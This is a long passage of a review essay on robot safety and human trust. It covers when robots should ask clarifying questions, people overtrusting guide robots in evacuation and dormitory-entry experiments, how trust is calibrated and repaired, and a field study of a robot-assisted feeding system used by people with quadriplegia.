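The models read a written description of the scene and the safety rules, and no robot moved, even in simulation. An AI assistant from the same family as one of the tested models drafted many of the instructions, and Derner alone checked them. The tests are evidence that a model can classify written instructions well, but not that a robot in a kitchen would recognise a metal bowl.

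### In surgery and on a real arm

Surgeons often give instructions whose meaning depends on what everybody can see. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery*, give the example of "cut", which names neither the tool nor the tissue. Their software describes the image from the camera inside the patient, checks which actions each tool can perform on each tissue, and uses a form of conformal prediction to decide whether the instruction is clear enough to carry out.

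The researchers tested the software on 60 ambiguous requests paired with images from recorded gallbladder operations. They chose requests that the image was enough to resolve, so ideally the software would not have had to ask about any. It resolved 35, failed to resolve 9 and flagged 16 as uncertain. The researchers count the 16 as potentially unsafe actions avoided, and an unnecessary question is better than a wrong cut. The 9 failures were "still ambiguous", which under the system's own rules should also lead to a question. If it did, the surgeon would have to answer questions about 25 of the 60 requests. The test included no requests that the image couldn't resolve, so we don't know whether the software would ask when it needs to.

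*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it decides to do. The paper's robot arm generates ten possible movements, uses a learned model to predict the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes in words. The distinct descriptions become the options in a multiple-choice question, along with "none of the above". If a single movement passes the conformal threshold, the arm carries it out. If several options pass, it asks. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take control and learns from what they do.

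In tests on a real arm, the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins or insert a table leg into one of two holes. Some instructions left out information the robot couldn't know, such as the user's dominant hand. With ambiguous instructions, asking raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over an earlier method that never asked, or about three more successes in 20 trials. In the cup task, people had to steer the arm for about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they watched it and stepped in whenever they saw fit. This comparison counts a question as one step of human effort, which makes answering look almost effortless. Yuan and colleagues didn't test unsafe instructions, and asking a person to take over is not the same as refusing.

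### Questions that people can answer

A well-timed question is of little use if the person can't answer it. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) studied how a robot should word its question when somebody says "bring me a drink" and there are several drinks.

The robot considers six attributes, such as colour, size and any text on the object, and calculates how much an answer about each would narrow the choice. With four equally likely cups, the uncertainty is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two cups are red and two are white, an answer about colour leaves two candidates and 1 bit of uncertainty, a gain of 1 bit. If all four differ in size, an answer about size gains the full 2 bits. The robot asks about the attribute with the highest gain and breaks ties in favour of the one people find easiest to remember.

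To find out what people remember, the researchers asked 1,200 people to look at a picture of an object, close the picture and rank the object's features. Text and colour generally ranked highest, and size ranked last for all six kinds of object. But the robot uses memorability only to break ties, so it would still ask about size in the example with four cups.

In the main test, which used pictures of 120 scenes, this method let software identify the right object from people's answers 88.5% of the time. The figure was 79.4% when a vision-language model worded the question freely, and 73.7% when the model chose one attribute to ask about. People also ranked this method's questions as the easiest of the three to answer, with an average rank of 1.36, against 2.67 for the freely worded ones. The comparison favours this method somewhat, because the researchers chose scenes in which a single attribute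 was enough to identify the object. People also saw a picture of the scene along with the questions, whereas someone answering a robot from another room has to remember what is there.

Even with the best questions, the robot ended up with the wrong object in 11.5% of cases. Some of these errors may come from the software rather than the people, but either kind violates KnowNo's assumption that the robot will choose correctly once a person answers its question. If a robot with an 85% success target asks in two thirds of cases and 11.5% of the answers lead it to the wrong choice, its success rate falls to about 78%.

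### Asking about something it should refuse

A clarifying question can also mislead people. Jackson and Williams (2018) argued that a robot that asks for details of a wrongful command may seem willing to obey it, and may weaken people's sense that the command is wrong. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to punch "the student". The robot asks whether they mean Alice or Bob, and when the person says Alice, it replies that punching her is forbidden. By then the robot has implied that it would punch one of them, and refusing to punch Alice doesn't show that it would also refuse to punch Bob.

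A robot may ask what a command means even when it would refuse the command either way. This happens because its language software typically generates a question as soon as it finds two people or things that a word could refer to, before any other part of the robot has checked whether the action is allowed. Jackson and Williams explain people's reaction with philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation expect each other to say only what is relevant and needed. A robot that would refuse either way has no need to know which student the person means, so a listener who hears it ask concludes that the answer matters.

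Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with videos. Online participants first watched a humanoid robot and a person talk about an experiment running on a computer in a laboratory. They then rated, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), how permissible the robot would think it was to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they thought it was themselves. Next, they watched a ten-second video. In one group's video, the person said "Please knock over the computer", and the robot asked whether it should knock over the one on the left or the one on the right. In the control group's video, the person asked the robot to inspect the computer, and the robot asked the same question about inspecting. All participants then gave both ratings again.

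The results supported both parts of the argument. After the question about knocking over a computer, people believed more strongly that the robot would consider this permissible and considered it more permissible themselves. An earlier experiment, in which people only read such dialogues, gave Bayes factors of 1,319 and 1,099 for two tests of the effect on what people thought of the robot, and 1,069 for the effect on their own judgment. A Bayes factor of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. Bayes factors this large are strong evidence of an effect, but they don't measure its size.

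It is less clear that people's moral norms became weaker. Someone who sees a colleague calmly ask a robot to knock over a computer may assume that the computer is broken or that there is another good reason. Nobody made such a request in the control group, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the robot's question from that of the person's command. People also gave their ratings straight after a short video, and the ratings concerned what a robot may do to a computer, so they don't show that anyone would later behave worse.

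The remedy in Jackson and Williams (2020), *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, is to check every possible reading before saying anything. The robot simulates each one and discards those that are forbidden or that it can't carry out. What it does next depends on how many readings are left:

- If none is left, it explains why it can't do any of them.
- If one is left, it says that it assumes the person meant this one, and starts.
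- If several are left, it asks about those and doesn't mention the others.

If told to punch the student, the robot would immediately say that it can't punch Alice or Bob because that is forbidden. The researchers also tested the method with people and report that it reduced both problems. If so, the robot's reply matters as well as the command.

The method would handle the microwave example well. KnowNo would ask which bowl the person meant, and so offer them the one that might start a fire. A robot that checked first would say that it assumes they mean the plastic bowl and put that one in. But the method helps only if the robot knows that metal is dangerous in a microwave. The robot could also guess wrong about harmless things. If the person wants the red mug and the robot can reach only the green one, it will say that it assumes they mean the green one and bring it, so they have to be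 listening to object.

CATWAY's losses don't include effects on people's norms. This hardly mattered in practice, because CATWAY asked about only three of the 852 unsafe instructions and refused the rest. Its question in the tests was also neutral. It asked the person to clarify exactly what they wanted, which seems less likely to suggest that the robot is willing to comply than asking which computer to knock over.

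### When people get tired of questions

Nobody in these studies lived with a robot that asks questions, so there is no direct evidence of how soon people tire of being asked. There is good evidence that robots can ask often. KnowNo's arm asked in 92% of its sorting runs. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, versions that had the model reason step by step before answering asked almost every time, even when the instruction was straightforward. If a household gave its robot 20 clear instructions a day and the robot behaved as CATWAY did in the household tests, the robot would question or refuse five or six of them. The real number may be lower, because many of the test instructions came from collections built to be difficult.

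Annoyance also affects safety. Suppose an owner finds questions twice as costly as Derner assumed. The robot should then execute an instruction that is either clear or unsafe if

$$
20(1-p) < 2p + 4(1-p)
$$

which gives $p > 8/9$. It will now act when there is almost an 11% chance that the instruction is unsafe, compared with about 5% before. An owner who simply wants fewer interruptions might not realise that they have also accepted more risk.

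People who are tired of questions may also answer without thinking. After asking a question, CATWAY must either execute the instruction or refuse it. If the instruction is either clear or unsafe, and $p$ is the probability that it is clear, CATWAY executes when $20(1-p) < 4p$, or $p > 5/6$. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that an instruction is clear and a 10% chance that it is unsafe, so it asks, and the owner says "yes, go ahead" without looking up. If the reply doesn't change the estimate, the expected penalty is 2.0 for executing and 3.6 for refusing, so the robot executes an instruction it had just rated too risky, although it has learned nothing.

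Derner tested a similar case, in which a scripted person answered questions about unsafe instructions with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." CATWAY still executed none of the instructions, while a version that needs only two answers from the model executed one. So the model's estimate seems to withstand simple insistence, at least when the danger is visible in the text. A person who gives a false reason might be more persuasive.

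Derner suggests tracking how often people confirm an instruction unchanged after the robot asks about it, since a rising rate would indicate that the robot asks too much. This is untested, and the rate would also rise if people had stopped paying attention, in which case asking less would not make the robot safer. Questions that can't be answered with a yes, such as "Which bowl?", would help to tell the two apart because they require at least some thought about the answer.

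A robot could also remember the answers. If the owner has said that the pale rug is off limits, the robot has no reason to ask again the next day. Other questions are worth repeating, such as whether it may touch someone, because the answer can change from one minute to the next.

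## When people trust a robot too much

An owner who says "yes, go ahead" without looking up is relying on the robot to have noticed any danger. If the robot often misses dangers, this reliance is overtrust. Overtrust undermines nearly every method described so far, because people push, warn or teach a robot only when they think it's necessary.

Much of the research on this problem is about robots that guide people out of buildings. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow such a robot in a fire after seeing it make mistakes.

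### Following a robot through smoke

The researchers recruited 42 people, most of them college students, and asked each to follow a robot to a conference room. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, participants expected to read an article and answer questions about it. They also knew the researchers were testing how well the robot guided people to a room, but nobody told them to expect an emergency.

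In the main experiment, the robot took 13 people straight to the conference room. It led another 13 into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it took them to the right one. While each participant was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit up in red and had its arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The participants had come in through a different door, which had exit signs.

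All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go wrong. Based on those 13, we can be 95% confident that at least 79% of similar people would do the same.

The researchers then tested three worse versions of the robot on the other 16 people. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* gives the group sizes, and R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) and Computerworld report what people did.

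| Robot's behaviour | People | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Guided well before the emergency | 13 | 13 |
| Guided badly before the emergency | 13 | 13 |
| Broke down before the emergency | 5 | 5 |
| Immobilized | 5 | 4 |
| Pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture | 6 | 2 |

(Four is the total of 37 followers minus those in the other groups.) Of the five people who did not follow, three left by the marked exit and two waited beside the robot. A researcher had told the five people in the third group that the robot was broken, and all of them still followed it. Only mistakes during the emergency itself stopped anyone from following. Even then, most of the people the robot directed to the dark room did not go back the way they had come.

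### Why people followed

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) report that several participants gave the robot's lit-up sign as a reason, because it made the robot seem more legitimate. Wagner adds that people focused on the robot and said they trusted it, and that few noticed the exit sign.

Participants also rated the emergency as unrealistic. If they didn't believe there was a fire, they had no reason to think following the robot was risky, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what people would do in a real fire. The researchers considered this explanation. They also considered that participants may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. Participants had, after all, agreed to follow it only minutes earlier.

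GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute where Robinette worked, suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. The result is still worrying, because a household robot also comes with a manufacturer's name and an official purpose, and its owner will probably assume that somebody has tested it.

Following the robot may also have been sensible. People had come in through the corridor where the smoke was, so the familiar way out led through smoke, while the robot pointed to another exit. Readers made similar objections in the comments on *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016). One suggested that people who had seen the robot break down might have assumed that the researchers had since repaired it. Following a robot is overtrust only if the robot is a worse guide than the person believes. Only the dark-room test, which had six participants,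 clearly meets this condition.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by replacing the robot with an illuminated sign or a person in a high-visibility jacket. If people followed those just as readily, the problem would be that they trust official-looking guidance in general.

### A robot at a dormitory door

Booth and colleagues tested people who had not agreed to take part, so nobody could have been obeying a researcher or trying to finish a study. The researchers put a small wheeled robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard, where notices discouraged residents from letting strangers in. A hidden operator had the robot ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?"

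Of 16 people who arrived alone, 3 (19%) let the robot in. The researchers then gave it a box of cookies, the name of an invented delivery company and the line "I am making a delivery", and 16 of 21 (76%) let it in. Groups let in the robot without these additions more often than individuals did (10 of 14, or 71%).

A robot's apparent official purpose therefore seems to matter a good deal, even without an experimenter in the background. But most individuals turned the plain robot away, so people do not trust every machine that speaks to them. A person might have got in as easily as the delivery robot. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 test in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

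### People in simulations are less forgiving

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online participants to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, choosing before each attempt whether to use a guide robot. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one either took 90 seconds or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. When the robot performed badly, participants' reported trust fell by 53%.

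The researchers had picked failures that were easy to recognize. In pilot tests, they also tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. So people may lose trust quickly once they realize a robot has failed, but take a long time to realize it. The delay is the bigger problem for a household, since a robot that drives smoothly over the wrong patch of floor doesn't look broken.

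Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a simulation that also varied what other people did. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either with or without mistakes, and then an emergency began. In one version, the robot then led people all the way to an exit. In the other, several robots stood along the route, each pointing towards the next. The table shows how many people followed.

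| What the person had seen | Robot leads the way | Robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | under 12% | 3% |

For the robot that led the way, an earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points and the crowd reduced it by 30, but the two together reduced it by more than 60. Perhaps people act on their doubts about a robot only when they have something else to follow. In the smoke-filled corridor, the robot was the most obvious guide. Following the crowd can also be a mistake, because crowds tend to head for the same exit and create deadly choke points there, as Nayyar (2020) points out in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*.

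Wagner's review also cites a physical evacuation test by another group, in which the robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. He says his own laboratory had "mixed results" when it tried to confirm its simulations with physical experiments. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people follow robots in every situation.

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may increase overtrust, partly because people shift responsibility to the robot. This would explain why people followed the faulty robot in the corridor but not in simulations, although it fits poorly with the low realism ratings. Confusion might explain the difference better, since participants' ratings on a confusion scale changed noticeably.

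### What people say and what they do

In the maze, whether people said they trusted the robot was strongly correlated with whether they used it ($\varphi = 0.745$). This coefficient compares two yes-or-no answers and is 1 when they always match. If half the people had said they trusted the robot and half had used it, 0.745 would mean that the answers matched for about 87% of people. The rest would have used a robot they didn't say they trusted, or avoided one they said they trusted.

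Even that may overstate the agreement. Participants answered the trust question after deciding whether to use the robot, so some may have made their answer fit the decision. Robinette, Howard and Wagner also point out that people may follow a robot because it is novel, or say out of politeness that they trust it.

The gap was wider at the dormitory. Among people who mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, 7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups helped it anyway. Some may have been joking, or may have thought of the bomb only when an interviewer asked about their concerns. But a questionnaire about trust would not have recorded the behaviour that mattered, holding the door open. These people don't quite fit the researchers' definition of overtrust, an unfounded belief that the robot carries no risk, because they had thought of the risk and still helped.

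Recordings of people's movements can also show changes of mind. Wagner reports that where people went in simulations often contradicted what they said about their own behaviour. Some walked towards the robot's exit at first and then followed the crowd. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) used video of 14 people in physical evacuations to build models that predict where an evacuee will move next.

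### Relying on a robot when it is right

A person's trust is calibrated if they rely on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Person relies on the robot | Person does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is right | the task gets done safely | needless intervention (undertrust) |
| Robot is wrong | possible harm (overtrust) | the person prevents the harm |

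Average trust doesn't measure calibration, which is how well people's trust matches whether the robot is right. Suppose the coffee robot makes 100 deliveries and chooses a safe route in 80 of them. At first its owner pays little attention to the route. She lets the robot carry on 80% of the time and steps in the other 20%, whether it is right or wrong. Then the robot gets an amber light that comes on when it is unsure, and she steps in mainly when the light is on.

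| | Before | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and she lets it carry on | 64 | 76 |
| Right, and she steps in | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong, and she lets it carry on | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong, and she steps in | 4 | 16 |

She relies on the robot in 80 of 100 deliveries both times. If she rates her trust at 6 out of 7 whenever she lets it carry on and 2 whenever she steps in, her average rating is 5.2 both times. But harmful reliance and needless intervention each fall from 16 deliveries to 4. A researcher who reported only the average rating would conclude that the light had no effect.

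The person can't always tell which row of the table applies. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions about a family healthcare robot that contradicts what the user remembers. If the robot reports that the user has already taken a tablet and the user remembers otherwise, either could be right, so believing the robot isn't necessarily overtrust. The best response is probably to count the tablets.

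Designers also disagree about which error to guard against. Wagner wants evacuation robots to look and act authoritative, because many people assume that an alarm is false and stay where they are. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists overtrust among the risks of giving robots authority in a crisis, and favours robots that keep out of the way. An authoritative manner presumably makes people follow a robot more often whether it is right or wrong, so it helps only if the robot is rarely wrong. Wagner accepts this condition, since his first principle is that having no evacuation robots is better than having ones that may increase the risk.

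### What a robot learns from silence

In an evacuation, a person who trusts a robot too much can follow it to the wrong exit. If a robot learns from people, too much trust can also lead it to repeat its mistakes, because an owner who doesn't object gives it nothing to learn from.

It is worse still if the robot treats silence as approval. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the pale rug is off limits. It assumes that the owner would object to nine in ten forbidden crossings and to no permitted ones. After three crossings without an objection, it calculates

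$$
P(\text{off limits}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1^3}{0.5 \times 0.1^3 + 0.5} \approx 0.1\%
$$

But suppose the owner trusts the robot so much that she hardly watches it, and would notice only one forbidden crossing in ten. She would then stay silent with a probability of 0.9 when the crossing is forbidden. Replacing 0.1 with 0.9 in the formula gives about 42%. The robot has become almost certain that it may cross the rug, though it has learned very little. To avoid this, it would need to estimate whether anyone was watching, for example from where the owner was looking.

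In Xie and colleagues' method, a late correction can be worse than no correction, because the robot discards any constraint that its current plan already breaks. If an owner looks up only when the cup is above the laptop and then pushes the arm away, the robot may permanently rule out the constraint she wanted.

Undertrust causes the opposite error. Suppose a nervous owner objects to one in five harmless crossings of the doormat. After ten crossings, the chance that she has objected at least once is

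$$
1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%
$$

Santos and colleagues' system only adds to its failure set, so a single spoken objection would keep the robot off the doormat permanently. Enough of these objections would make the robot too cautious. A cautious request is not always a mistake, since the owner may not want wheels on her doormat. Her limit is mistaken only if she would drop it after learning how safely the robot crosses.

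### Apologies, excuses and warnings

Robinette, Howard and Wagner cite a meta-analysis of 11 papers in which a robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust. The correlation was only 0.34, so performance accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust. Other influences, such as what the robot says about itself, could account for much of the rest.

Wagner's slides describe simulated office evacuations that tested ways to repair trust after a robot had led people along a roundabout route. More than 1,600 people took part. The robot apologised, promised to do better, or blamed its camera or map and claimed to have fixed the problem. Other messages gave a reason to follow it, such as "This exit is closer." Participants then had to choose an exit, so the experiments measured whether people relied on the robot as well as their opinions.

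Apologies and promises repaired trust, but the timing mattered. In one comparison, about 23% of people trusted the robot when the message came straight after the mistake, and about 70% did when it came just before they chose an exit. Messages that had no content or appeared too briefly for people to take in did not repair trust.

Regaining people's trust is a success only if the robot deserves it. Suppose a robot is right 60% of the time, and a well-timed apology raises the share of people who follow it from 23% to 70%. Out of 100 people, the number who follow correct guidance rises from about 14 to 42, but the number who follow wrong guidance also rises, from about 9 to 28. The apology triples harmful reliance because it doesn't help people tell good guidance from bad.

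An explanation has the same weakness if the robot gives it whether or not it is true. When the delivery robot at the dormitory gave a reason for coming in, people let it in four times as often, although the company didn't exist. The cookies and the branding changed too, so the explanation may account for only part of the increase. An explanation such as "The other exit is blocked" is more useful because people can check it, but a person in thick smoke may not have time.

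Robinette argues that robots should tell people when not to trust them. The timing of the warning probably matters too. All five people who were told before the emergency that the robot was broken still followed it, while mistakes during the emergency deterred some people. The groups were tiny, but the apologies show a similar pattern, since messages worked best when people were making their decision. An amber light on the coffee robot should therefore come on as the robot approaches the rug, while the owner can still act. A general notice in the manual that the robot sometimes makes mistakes would probably help much less.

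When the robot is confident but wrong, the amber light would stay off. An owner who had learned to step in only when it was on would be less likely to notice the mistake than before.

### Does the chance to correct a robot raise trust?

People might trust a robot more just because they can correct it, even if it doesn't improve. The evacuation experiments can't settle this, because participants could only follow the robot or leave it. A direct test would need three groups. The first group could not correct the robot. The second could, and the robot would learn from their corrections. The third could also correct the robot, but it would reply "understood" each time without changing its behavior. If the third group relied on the robot more than the first, then being able to correct it would increase reliance by itself.

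In the study by Bajcsy and colleagues, people could push the robot in both conditions, but they gave it a low rating for understanding them when it didn't learn from the push. So being able to push a robot is not enough to convince people that it understands them if they can see it go straight back to its old route. In the coffee study by Yang, Chen and colleagues, people did not rate the robot as significantly safer when it used their own limits.

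In both studies, though, people soon saw what the robot did next. At home, the owner might wait much longer. If the situation she corrected comes up in one delivery out of 50 and the robot makes three deliveries a day, she will wait about 17 days on average to find out whether it learned anything. Until then she has only its reply to go on. In the trust-repair experiments, people relied more on a robot that apologised or promised to do better, even though they hadn't seen it improve. Accepting a correction is not the same as apologising, but "understood, I'll keep off the rug" is also a promise, so it may be enough to increase her trust.

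The robot could shorten the wait by showing the owner its new route as soon as she corrects it. If the route still crossed the rug, she would know straight away that the robot had not learned.

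## A feeding robot used outside the laboratory

A person with paralysis below the neck can't step out of the way of a robot they don't trust, as other people usually can. They may also be unable to push away an arm that is bringing a fork to their mouth, or to call for help while they are chewing.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that people in this position used to eat ordinary meals. The arm has a camera on its wrist and a force sensor in its fork, and it can be mounted on a wheelchair, a hospital table or a tripod. Users control it through a web page on their own phone or tablet, with their usual input device. In an earlier test outside the laboratory, described in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a man ate yogurt at home with a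 much larger robot, using buttons for scooping, wiping and feeding. But most research tests one part of the job, such as picking up food, under controlled conditions.

Two men with quadriplegia helped design the new system and are co-authors of the paper. One of them, Tyler Schrenk, worked with the team on a list of 15 things that could go wrong, such as the user coughing, tapping the wrong button or being unable to use voice control because of noise. He pointed out that users could deal with many of these themselves if they could control and adjust the robot. The emergency button failed during the third meal, a problem the list did not include.

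### One bite

By default, the robot waits for the user at several points in each bite.

| Stage | What the user does | What works without the user |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing food | Taps a point on the camera picture, then one of three suggested outlines | The arm stays still |
| Picking it up | Can pause, go back or retry | The arm aborts a movement if the force exceeds about 50 newtons |
| Holding it near the plate | Checks the bite, then asks for it or sends it back | The arm waits |
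| Facing the user | Confirms the approach | Software looks for the face |
| Moving to the mouth | Can pause; sets the speed and stopping distance beforehand | The arm aborts the movement above 1 newton |
| At the mouth | Eats, then sends the arm away | The arm waits |

One newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams. Nanavati and colleagues note that their limits are far below the maximum in the standard for robots that work beside people. But the force limit takes effect only after contact, and a fork can injure an eye much more easily than an arm. Other protections keep the fork away from the face until the final approach. For example, when the arm moves between its usual positions, the planner treats an imaginary wall about 30 cm in front of the face as solid.

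The user also has an emergency button that doesn't depend on the phone. A separate watchdog program checks 60 times a second that it can detect the button and the force sensor, and that nobody has pressed the button. If no all-clear message arrives from the watchdog for half a second, the arm stops. At the final approach's speed limit of 12 cm/s, the arm could travel 6 cm in that time. The force limit would normally still protect the user, but not if the force sensor has failed.

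### Six meals on campus

In the first study, five participants aged 42 to 62 and Jonathan Ko, the other co-designer, each ate one meal in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. They chose the food, and researchers cut it into bite-sized pieces.

| Person | Controls the app by | Bites eaten | Median time per bite | Problems the user solved | Researchers' interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
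| P1 | Voice | 15 | 2 min 26 s | 8 | 1 |
| P2 | Stylus | 24 | 1 min 10 s | 2 | 10 |
| P3 | Stylus | 31 | 1 min 0 s | 7 | 7 |
| P4 | Touch | 30 | 1 min 10 s | 22 | 3 |
| P5 | Touch | 23 | 1 min 15 s | 5 | 1 |
| Ko | Mouth joystick | 14 | 1 min 41 s | 3 | 2 |

The robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts (75%). It brought the fork to where the person could eat from it 94% of the time for P1 and every time for the others.

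Users solved 47 problems and researchers stepped in 24 times, or about once for every six bites eaten. P1 solved eight of his nine problems, and P2 solved two of her 12. (The paper's text swaps these two people's percentages.) Most of P2's problems were ones she could not have fixed from the app, such as a crooked fork in the gripper or software that needed restarting. A carer could straighten a fork, but few could restart a force sensor's software. So the results support Schrenk's view that users can overcome many problems, but not the idea that they could have managed these meals without technical help.

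### When a stop command fails

During P3's meal, the arm made an extremely large movement on its way to the plate. A researcher pressed the emergency button, but the press did not register, and a second researcher had to shut down the arm's control software. At the next meal, the arm made another extremely large movement. Ko pressed the button, and the arm stopped immediately.

After Ko's meal, the team replaced the button's worn adapter and made the planner reject paths with very large joint rotations. The watchdog checks the button's connection but apparently hadn't detected the fault. A device can appear connected and still fail to transmit a press, so the surest test is to press the button before each meal and see whether the arm stops.

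The app is a poor substitute for the button when a user's mouth is full. P1 could not use voice control while he was chewing or while anyone was talking. His phone once registered a number he said in conversation as a command and opened another page. This did no harm, but a similar error could make the robot move. To click with his joystick, Ko had to suck air through a straw, which can make him choke if he is chewing. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes another system, FEAST, that lets users create their own gestures to control the robot. Gestures would help people who cannot speak, although a cough might hide a gesture or look like one.

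Sign-in requests and browser tabs covered the touchscreen app 13 times during P4's meal. At least twice, this happened while the arm was moving, and the app cancelled the movement because it was no longer on the screen. That is the right default, because the user can't pause the arm when the controls are hidden.

Stopping the arm doesn't move the fork away, however. If someone starts to cough with the fork at their lips, they have to use the app to make the arm back away. Perhaps the button could make the arm retreat slowly when the path is clear, and a second press could stop all movement. This would need careful testing, because backing away could also cause harm if the fork is still in the person's mouth.

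### Ten meals at home

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. According to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), both studies took place in 2024. The robot brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth by itself in six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80% by itself in five. In the other meals he steered the arm more from the app, which the campus participants could not do.

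An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning that a carer stays nearby to help now and then. His carers still prepared food, refilled the plate and checked whether the robot had dropped anything. They also worried that it limited what he could eat, since it could not manage foods such as ramen. A spoon might help, but users' concerns about spoon feeding include whether the food can be carried safely (Rainbolt and Sathanur, 2026).

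Lighting caused a more serious problem because reflections on Ko's forehead interfered with the face detector. A carer once put a cap on his head to help. When adjustments like this didn't work, he refused to let the arm approach by itself because he didn't want it "nearing my eyes". He steered it himself, which took many movements. Later he found a resting position for the arm from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, so he needed only one button.

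His solution bypassed face detection but kept the force limit. It was probably safer than relying on a detector that misidentified reflections as faces, as long as his head stayed where it was when he chose the position. If he slid down in bed, pressing the same button might bring the fork to his eye.

### Who may loosen a limit?

Users can change the arm's main positions, its speed near the mouth, how far away it stops, and which steps need confirmation. The settings menu does not include the force limits. Carers have less formal control, but they can remove a protection without changing the software, for example by leaving the emergency button out of reach.

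The new limit on joint rotation soon prevented P4's robot from finding a path to its resting position after it had picked up a bite. A researcher stopped the software, raised the limit and restarted it. The limit was partly meant to prevent large swings that might frighten people, so P4 had a clear interest in the decision to raise it. The researchers noted the participant's consent in their log when they moved a plate for P1 and for P3, but not when they raised this limit.

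Ko also ran into rotation limits at home, when the planner rejected every path to a piece of food. He steered the arm to a different starting point and let it plan again. This seems a better way to handle an overly strict limit, because he watched the arm during the exception and the limit still applied to the next movement. But the user must be able to steer a robot arm, and some will find that too tiring.

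He did not want control over everything. The planner uses a model of the user's body, the furniture and nearby obstacles, and when the researchers discussed letting him adjust that model, he said, "Totally automate that." They still concluded that users must be able to change it, because he could choose only between ready-made versions. An easier interface might satisfy both him and the researchers. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studies less tiring ways for people with paralysis to tell a robot how fast to move, how far away to stay and how often to notify them. However, it deliberately leaves out feeding, where misunderstanding a distance would matter most.

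### Is it worth confirming every step?

With every confirmation switched on, a bite takes at least five inputs, or about 115 per meal at the campus average of 23 bites. The theory of when to ask assumes that each question burdens the person, and here the burden depends heavily on the person's body and device. P2 had to pull herself sideways on her armrest to reach the top of her phone with a stylus. She rated the physical demand at 50 out of 100, compared with an average of 27 in other studies of users with special needs. Ko had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick and send the arm away.

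Everyone except P3 rated the workload below 37 out of 100, the average for such studies, but four of the five participants said speed was what feeding robots most needed to improve. Removing confirmations would not help all of them equally. The people who used touch or a stylus typically took about 6 seconds to choose a bite, and the robot's planning and movement took up most of P4's time. P1 took 22 seconds to choose, then waited about 30 seconds until he had finished chewing and could tell the arm to leave. He would therefore gain the most from automation, but he also had the most trouble using the app to stop the arm.

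Users can automate each step separately, so they can automate some and control the others themselves. Moving the fork away from the mouth is a good step to automate. Moving it toward the face is riskier, especially in bad light. During P1's meal, an early version of the software withdrew the arm when he pressed "back", then immediately returned it to his face because he had automated the approach. The researchers fixed this before the next meal.

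*WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to estimate when a person wants a bite. Its questionnaire measures mental workload, physical workload and feeling in control separately, which is useful because a system could reduce both kinds of workload but also make the person feel less in control.

Ko thought being able to take over was worth some effort. He said he would have been frustrated if the robot had kept failing and he couldn't intervene, but "it is within my control". He could eat while watching television but not while working, because he had to pay attention to the robot. On campus, P1 talked for about two minutes with the arm in front of his face before he remembered to send it away, and P5 did much the same for a minute. Five days at home is too short to tell whether someone would eventually confirm each approach without looking.

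### What six people can show

The main results table counts failures and interventions but doesn't count injuries separately. Even if none of the 137 campus bites hurt anyone, and we treat the bites as independent, we can be 95% confident only that the injury rate is below about 2.2% per bite. With three 23-bite meals a day, a 2.2% rate would mean more than one injury a day. The sample therefore can't show that the robot is safe enough for daily use, particularly since one researcher was always watching the software.

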